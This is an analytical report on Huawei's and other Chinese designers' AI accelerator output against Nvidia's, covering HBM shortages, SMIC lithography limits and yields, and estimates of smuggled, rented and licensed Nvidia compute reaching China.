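Chinese chipmakers are winning more of their home market, but their combined output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Most forecasts focus on Huawei, the largest of these chipmakers. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's main constraint in 2026, and that the low speed of each chip will matter increasingly from about 2028.

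### The Ascend roadmap

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Its successor, the 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth, and the 950DT is for decode and training.

| Chip | Release | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Dense 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) |
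|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2024 | 128 | 3.2 | None (752 at 16 bits) |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 128 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 288 | 9.6 | About 2,000 |
| 970 | 2028 | | 14.4 | About 4,000 |

Huawei announced at its annual conference on September 17, 2026, that it would release the Ascend 960DT chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned (董, *华为全联接大会*, 2026). The 960PR will follow in the third quarter, then the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory (ServerNews, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, 2026).

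Epoch AI and McGuire had both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Epoch AI got this figure by dividing the speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip in the 4-bit format, 35,000 TFLOP/s, by the 2,000 TFLOP/s of Huawei's 950. If the 960DT arrives on time with twice the 950's speed, Nvidia's chip will be about nine times as fast.

Releasing the 960DT earlier does little to ease the memory shortage, however. It is twice as fast as the larger 950DT but also has twice the memory, so it does no more arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM. Huawei will also need either better memory than China now makes in volume or more stacks per chip.

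### Epoch AI's forecast for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia's total combines a gap in units with a larger gap in speed per chip:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia ÷ Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 |

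Huawei produces just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. It makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has, on average, less than a sixth of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

To get the 1.5 million figure, Epoch AI estimated how much memory of each kind Huawei could obtain and matched it to the chips that could use it. The compute is then calculated from the speeds above, so a 950, at 1,000 TFLOP/s against the H100's 1,979, counts as 0.51 H100e.

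| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's total. A third of the chips use foreign memory, and they provide over 40% of the compute. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only 14% of the compute.

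The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls them highly speculative. The total has better support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, and IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of the year, which is consistent with that if production speeds up. McGuire's median case, from December 2025, is one million chips in 2026, with Huawei's compute below 3% of Nvidia's and falling to 1% in 2027.

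### Lithography and transistor density

SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits about 224 million. At half the density, a Chinese designer needs twice the silicon for the same number of transistors, and the chip generally uses more power. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on N+3, found that density had improved but a large gap in efficiency remained (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

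The gap comes from export controls on lithography. ASML cannot sell extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China, so SMIC relies on immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can print 28-nanometer-class features in one exposure, but SMIC needs repeated exposures to reach the 7-nanometer class, and each one is another chance to misalign the pattern. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase transistor density by only about 20%. TSMC plans a 1.6-nanometer-class process by 2028, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

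Controls on DUV machines are looser. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), noted that ASML could still ship an older immersion model capable of 7-nanometer-class work to China, even to certain SMIC sites. It also found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American restrictions six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to stockpile equipment.

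China has begun to make immersion lithography machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five, which chip factories were testing. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would make such machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That forecast now looks cautious, though it could still be right because five machines in testing are not commercial production.

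Other evidence suggests that progress will be slow. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine capable of 7-nanometer work. Chinese suppliers also have under 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion lithography needs. SMEE, an older Chinese toolmaker, claims that over 90% of the key components in its new machines are domestic, according to *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026), but that figure doesn't measure the machines' precision.

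Domestic DUV machines would let SMIC keep expanding if the Netherlands and Japan stopped selling DUV machines to China, as supporters of the MATCH Act want. They wouldn't make SMIC's transistors smaller, since SMIC already has ASML's DUV machines. SMIC needs EUV machines to print finer patterns at a reasonable cost.

In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more, and a dimmer source makes each exposure take longer. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the Chinese source three to five years from mass production. A complete prototype machine reportedly exists in Shenzhen. According to *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an anonymous website, Reuters reported in December 2025 that the machine might produce working chips between 2028 and 2030.

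An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's position with ASML's in 2004, about 15 years before chips made with EUV went on sale. China could move faster than ASML did because it knows the method works and can hire engineers who have built EUV machines. But even if China produces a first working chip in 2030, SMIC would still be years away from equipping whole factories with EUV.

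### Yield, die size and wafers

Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, a simple formula describes it:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI's illustrative yield of 70% for a 137-square-millimeter die implies 0.0026 defects per square millimeter. At that density, a 665-square-millimeter die, the size used in the 910C, would yield about 18%. A 400-square-millimeter die, the size used in the 950, would yield 35%. Huawei would therefore get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the smaller die.

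That probably explains why the 950 has less processing power by the US government's measure than the chip it replaces. McGuire sees the decline as a sign that SMIC struggles to make advanced chips, and suggests that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier Ascend dies. Both explanations could be true, because Huawei would have more reason to shrink its dies if SMIC's yields were poor.

SMIC's yields are secret. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited reports of yields below 50% for its 7-nanometer process, against 90% at TSMC. American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment contribute to the difference, since factories with worse machines produce more defects. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimated that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while comparable chips take about three months at TSMC. Slow production makes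 yields harder to improve because engineers wait longer to see whether a change worked.

Until recently Huawei avoided much of this problem by getting dies from TSMC through other companies, in violation of the export rules. The foundry rule of January 2025 addresses this route. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies this way, enough for 1.4 million 910Cs. In September 2025 they expected Huawei to use them up within nine months, so SMIC now has to supply most of Huawei's logic dies.

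Analysts disagree about whether it can. Patel and colleagues concluded that logic would no longer limit Ascend production. They put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A rough calculation supports them. A wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies, of which 49 would work at a 35% yield. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's forecast need 2.14 million dies:

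2.14 million ÷ 49 ÷ 12 ≈ 3,600 wafers a month

That is 6% of SMIC's estimated capacity. Yet in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) argue that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia in China than any weakness in chip design. Phone processors use some of that capacity, and chip designers without Huawei's standing may have to wait longer for theirs.

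Epoch AI's own forecast also implies that something besides HBM limits production. Half of the Ascend chips it expects in 2026 are 950PRs, which don't use HBM. If SMIC had wafers to spare, Huawei could make more 950PRs, unless it lacks the slower memory they use, the packaging, or customers for a chip that suits only some AI work.

SMIC's accounts don't show whether China can make enough AI chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised prices. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) attributes the unexpected growth to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips for AI systems, not to accelerators.

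Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimated that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and cited reports that these factories could together outproduce SMIC.

### High-bandwidth memory

The December 2024 rule on HBM was rumored for several months before it was announced, and enforcement began a month after the announcement. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that month, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each.

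Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. After that, the number of Ascend chips with HBM will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. China's government seems to regard memory as the bottleneck too. In trade talks in 2025, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography or TSMC.

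CXMT started making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, in the summer of 2026, as The Information first reported in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company planned to start mass production at the end of the year, although only 20% to 30% of its stacks worked. SK Hynix's yield is roughly 70%, according to *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (EconoTimes, 2026). CXMT sent samples to Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon in October.

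HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that CXMT's yield is about 30% in making the memory dies and 70% in stacking them. Together these give an overall yield of about 21%. CXMT's main difficulty is therefore with the dies, even though stacking is what sets HBM apart from ordinary memory. Matching SK Hynix's yield would roughly triple CXMT's output from the same wafers. CXMT's stacks have eight layers, and their performance is closer to HBM3, the previous type.

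American controls cover some of the equipment CXMT needs, but Patel and colleagues found large gaps. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools, could still buy equipment from Japan for the vertical connections through each stack, and in September 2025 was not on the Entity List. CXMT also has plenty of money. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Much of the growth came from high prices for ordinary memory, which also give CXMT a reason not to convert too many production lines to HBM.

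### Why output from Chinese HBM could stay near 1%

Epoch AI also modeled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, excluding the 950PR. It assumed that CXMT will process 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumed that Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers buy more, and that each wafer will take five months to become part of a finished accelerator. In the model, Huawei's output reaches about one million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million.

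Chinese memory production grows very fast in this forecast, but Nvidia gets more compute from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9.1 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The ratio for 2028 depends heavily on one Nvidia chip, Rubin Ultra. Nvidia first planned to give it about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, but later reports suggested as little as 192 because memory is scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. With the original amount, Nvidia could build only about a quarter as many of the chips from the same memory supply, and Huawei's share would be closer to 4%.

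Patel and colleagues were even more pessimistic in September 2025. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, and thought Huawei could not make even a million without more foreign memory. But Huawei got around part of the shortage with the 950PR, which Patel and colleagues had expected to be unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR can handle prefill while the scarcer 950DTs generate the answers.

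They also estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026, or 3.8 million H100e. That is more than four times Epoch AI's forecast and about 17% of Nvidia's output. By these figures, the memory controls have prevented most of Huawei's potential production, but Huawei would not have matched Nvidia without them.

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about Chinese memory. It places CXMT one generation behind SK Hynix, with HBM4 planned for 2027 and a chance to catch up around 2028. Epoch AI puts the gap at two generations. The October reports fit Epoch AI's estimate better, since CXMT's HBM3E performs more like HBM3 and most of it fails.

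### CANN and CUDA

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, appeared in 2018 or 2019, more than a decade after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report complaints about CANN's bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and other large customers move their programs to CANN, which is expensive and hard to do for thousands of smaller companies. Parekh writes in *AI* that the Financial Times still found in 2026 that the difficulty of using CANN greatly raised customers' costs.

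No US rule stops Huawei from improving its software. As Huang warns, the chip controls may even help Huawei by giving Chinese developers a reason to use CANN and report its faults. But American rules make it risky for companies outside China to use Ascend chips, which keeps away some programmers who might otherwise contribute.

Huawei has tried to make it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to its Ascends. It has published much of the code for its CANN software and worked to make PyTorch, the most common framework for building AI models, run on Ascends. The Ascend 950 also supports the way CUDA programs organize parallel work, which earlier Ascends did not, though this takes up some space on an already smaller die. Leading Chinese developers can probably make these chips work well for their own models before CANN becomes convenient for everyone else, but they still prefer Nvidia chips for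 training when they can get them.

### Joining thousands of chips

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's current system links 72 GPUs in a single rack. Huawei's next design, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has room for 8,192 chips. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, conceded in 2025 that a single Ascend could not match Nvidia's chips but called the SuperPoDs the most powerful systems in the world, ComSoc Techblog reports.

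A full Atlas 950 would have about 4,100 H100e of computing power, about the same as 23 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. Its advantage is that all the chips share one fast network. This helps with mixture-of-experts models, because engineers can spread the experts over many chips so each chip stores less. The messages between experts are small, so the speed of each link matters less than usual.

Data crossing Huawei's full system may meet congestion, though. The links are organized in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but not how fast distant chips can exchange it. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but finds too little evidence from real use to conclude that they make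 up for weaker chips.

Huawei also has not shown that it can build many full-size Atlas 950 systems, which have 8,192 chips each. The system it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). In September Huawei announced that it had deployed over 1,000 linked systems, but most must be CloudMatrix 384s or other small versions. If all were full-size, they would contain 8.2 million Ascend chips, more than five times Epoch AI's forecast for the year. The 320,000 950DT chips in that forecast would fill only 39 full-size Atlas 950s.

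The successor, due in late 2027, will link up to 15,488 chips. Huawei plans to put optical components next to the processors, replacing 48,000 separate optical modules with 5,500 larger units. 董 reports that this will save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time between failures. Reliability matters in a system with so many parts because a single broken link can interrupt a training run.

### Memory bandwidth and inference

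Total processing performance and H100e understate how well Huawei's chips run models. Huawei's 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and, if it costs about $20,000 as Epoch AI assumes, is half the price. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, instead of about 0.5% and 1%.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one GB300 is worth about two of Huawei's 950DTs in memory, three to five in inference and eight to ten in training. These figures come from an engineering model, not measurements. They imply that Huawei's disadvantage is roughly twice as large in training as in inference.

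Cunningham also estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the 910C uses three times as much. Matching the GB300 would remove one common objection to running models on Ascends, although Huawei's customers still need more chips, racks and network equipment for the same work.

### Stacked logic

Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits after 2030 by placing one logic die on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Each layer would still have 5- to 7-nanometer-class transistors, but two layers would fit nearly twice as many over the same area. Some signals would also travel a short distance between layers instead of across the chip. Huawei aims for the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031.

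Huawei is trying the stacking method on phone processors first. It reports 54% higher density and 41% lower power for its 2026 Kirin chip. Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and run cool. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone-sized dies work, so about half of two-die stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). At 800 square millimeters, only about 1% of stacks would work. Both figures exclude losses from joining the dies. Huawei could improve on these rates by testing the dies first and stacking only the good ones.

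US export controls don't cover most of the machines used to bond two layers of a stacked chip, and Chinese packaging companies have decades of experience. The controls do cover some of the equipment for making the vertical connections in chips with three or more layers, and Huawei may need that many layers to reach its 2031 target. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack logic dies in 2028, using dies about twice as dense as SMIC's.

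### Other Chinese designers

Alibaba, Cambricon and Baidu together shipped about 320,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, 56% as many as Huawei, according to IDC. Their chips are probably slower than Huawei's. McGuire's comparison of Cambricon's output with Huawei's implies about 0.24 H100e per Cambricon chip.

If the three companies ship 640,000 chips in the full year at that speed, they will add about 150,000 H100e. If their chips instead match Huawei's average of 0.59 H100e, they will add about 380,000 H100e. Either way, the four companies' output would be between 4.5% and 5.5% of Nvidia's.

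Including the other designers adds less to the forecast based on Chinese HBM because they draw on the same supply. If they got as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei does, all the HBM that Epoch AI expects from CXMT and XMC would support about 1.5 million H100e in 2028, or 1.5% of Nvidia's output.

### What would have to change by 2030

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese manufacturers process two million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and devote 30% of them to HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei's Ascend chips also double in speed with each generation. Under these assumptions, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, about a seventh of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

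For Huawei to catch up by 2030, several of the assumptions behind this forecast would have to fail together:

- China has no EUV machines in volume production before 2030.
- The United States and South Korea keep enforcing the HBM controls. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and raise its output to only 11% of Nvidia's.
- Accelerators continue to need HBM. A new kind of model could need less memory bandwidth, but Nvidia would benefit as well.
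- Huawei's chips improve no faster than its roadmap, and better software does not make up the difference.
- Nvidia's output stays at least as high as in 2028. A crisis over Taiwan could cut it sharply, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

Even with unlimited HBM, Huawei would not have enough wafers to match Nvidia. If SMIC devoted all 80,000 of its advanced wafers a month in 2027 to Huawei's 950 chip, at a 35% yield, Huawei could make about 23 million chips a year, providing 12 million H100e. That is roughly half of Nvidia's output in 2026. To match it, Huawei would need more memory and either many more wafers or EUV machines to make denser ones.

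China can meet more modest goals much sooner. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for most of a year, could support the development of a model on the scale of Kimi K3. That is 3% to 7% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Parekh reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts Chinese companies will supply 86% of a $67 billion domestic market in 2030. Those sales would total about $58 billion, an eighth of Nvidia's current annual revenue, so China could buy most of its accelerators at home and still have far less compute than the United States. For now, even the home market is short of chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September it could not keep up with demand.

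## How much restricted computing power reaches China anyway

Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably give Chinese companies more computing power than the chips they openly own. Smuggling breaks American export law, while renting was mostly legal until November 2026. A third channel, licensed sales of H200s, has delivered little so far.

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) for smuggling and from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* for rental. The figure for licensed sales is from Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

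| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Through 2025 |
| Rented outside China | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Spring 2026 |
| H200s sold under license | 40,000 | | December 2025 to November 2026 |

The 40,000 H200s are less than 5% of the number of chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved for sale to China through May 2026.

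### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

A smuggled chip usually changes hands at least twice. Someone outside China buys and diverts it, then a dealer sells it to a user in China. Epoch AI estimated the volume at each step separately and combined the results.

It listed the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of the total: servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and chips that the Singapore company Megaspeed imported and Nvidia could not find (111,000 H100e).

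Epoch AI then discounted the allegations. Prosecutors valued the Super Micro servers at $2.5 billion but explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China, so Epoch AI counted between half and all of the servers. It allowed for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips had been smuggled, and cut all the figures by about another 20% to account for inaccurate reports. It then divided the total by the share of smuggling that becomes publicly known. Its median estimate of that share is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

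A rough version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others:

(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The detection rate affects the estimate most. With a rate of 80%, the calculation above gives about 190,000 H100e, and with 10% it gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible.

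For resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then added chips that bypass dealers. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year and together handling about 82% of the trade. The middle of each range, on a multiplicative scale, gives

75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips in 2024

The full resale model has a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025. The final estimate of 660,000 is an average of the two models, with more weight on diversion. Most of this computing power arrived in 2025, when Blackwell chips became available and the United States temporarily stopped sales of the H20. Epoch AI estimates that the chips China bought legally or made itself amount to about 1.2 million H100e, so smuggling would account for roughly a third of the country's total.

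The final range is narrower than either model's because averaging lets their errors cancel. But both models depend on what journalists notice and share some cases, so the errors may cancel less than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true figure exceeds 300,000, yet the 90% range of its diversion model starts at 180,000.

Other estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. ChinaTalk's estimate, with a median of 452,000 H100e through 2025, builds on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that also inspired Epoch AI's resale model. A single case can also change these figures substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public.

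### Malaysian and Chinese customs records

Trade statistics provide a separate check, because a server shipped from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' records. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

A smuggler has to hide a server's destination when it leaves Malaysia but has less reason to hide its arrival, since selling these chips is legal in China. Legitimate trade also produces gaps between export and import figures, because import values usually include freight and insurance, and two customs services may classify the same goods differently. But these differences would not normally make one figure six times the other. Epoch AI says the $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

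In Epoch AI's list of cases, an H100e costs roughly $18,000 to $25,000 before the smuggler's markup. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, or between a fifth and just over a quarter of the 660,000.

Nanos and colleagues made a similar comparison for Taiwan and found that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's figures, and Epoch AI's Malaysian comparison may not include it.

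Prices are better evidence. Servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, according to Nanos and colleagues. Ordinary servers under the same customs code cost far less.

### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources for this figure and has not published a full derivation. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip.

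The total in H100e depends on the kind of chip, because newer chips do more work per watt. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s. Grunewald writes that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as 141,000 H100e. The same mix of chips at 1.5 gigawatts would provide at most 2.1 million H100e.

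Both results are well above Epoch AI's median, but they cover almost a year more. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e arrived in 2025. If smuggling continued at that pace, Epoch AI's total would have reached 1.1 million H100e by November 2026, the low end of the range for SemiAnalysis's figure.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rented out computing power, and US officials suspect it also smuggled chips. Grunewald, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg and others, writes that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 through November 2025. It installed many of them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership was opaque and that its ultimate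 owners might have ties to China.

Whether some of Megaspeed's chips went to China is disputed. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia hasn't said how many it found in the warehouses. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

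On December 8, 2026, prosecutors tied Megaspeed to smuggling in court papers, which appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially done so (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against a Chinese citizen for conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some of which allegedly have ties to the Chinese military. His alleged partners are a co-founder of Super Micro and a Super Micro sales manager, whom prosecutors first charged in March (Justice Department, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The co-founder is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives, so no court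 has tested the allegations. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

The new indictment also suggests that Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice, because it treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases when they seemed to involve different suppliers. Leaving Megaspeed out of the rough calculation above lowers the result from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. The result would fall to the same figure if Nvidia were found to have located every chip.

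Other reports suggest that Epoch AI's estimate is too low. The Information reported, citing two people, that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. That would be more than half of the 466,000 chips behind Epoch AI's estimate. Grunewald notes that nobody knows how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

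### Huang's testimony

Nvidia had long denied or played down smuggling. When banned B300s turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That was defensible from Nvidia's point of view, since 660,000 H100e is around 6% of the computing power it had sold by the end of 2025, but the same chips might be a third of China's total.

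In a statement prepared for a closed House interview on December 1, Huang wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang admitted under oath that day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee's Republican majority said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why the sales had stopped.

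Huang first publicly acknowledged smuggling at the Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, and that Megaspeed later did not want Nvidia to examine some of its chips. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

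Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged in his testimony that smuggling happens. The testimony did not establish how much smuggling there is or that Megaspeed was responsible. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and could not control what happened to its chips several sales later. According to Hendrix's transcript, Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to the American people.

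Senators also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. In his House statement, Huang wrote that he did not believe he had ever given her confidential information.

It is still unclear what the government told Nvidia. Nvidia says BIS never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent a letter requiring a license for sales to it. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters since January 2025. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

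### Chips rented abroad

Rental was mostly legal, but it is harder to measure than smuggling because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk added up the clusters that Chinese companies are known or thought to use, including projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and smaller ones in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk then multiplied the total to allow for unreported clusters, using a multiplier that is largely a guess.

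*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents the equivalent of between 670,000 and 9 million H100 chips (H100e). The top of that range would be almost half of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022. Cloud companies also serve many other customers, so the true figure is probably much closer to the bottom.

ChinaTalk's median of about one million H100e dates from spring 2026. If rented computing power then grew as fast as the world's total, which multiplies by about 2.5 each year, it would have reached roughly 1.7 million H100e by November, when BIS restricted rental. No survey of the clusters supports the higher number, but it is a reasonable estimate of how much computing power the restriction could affect.

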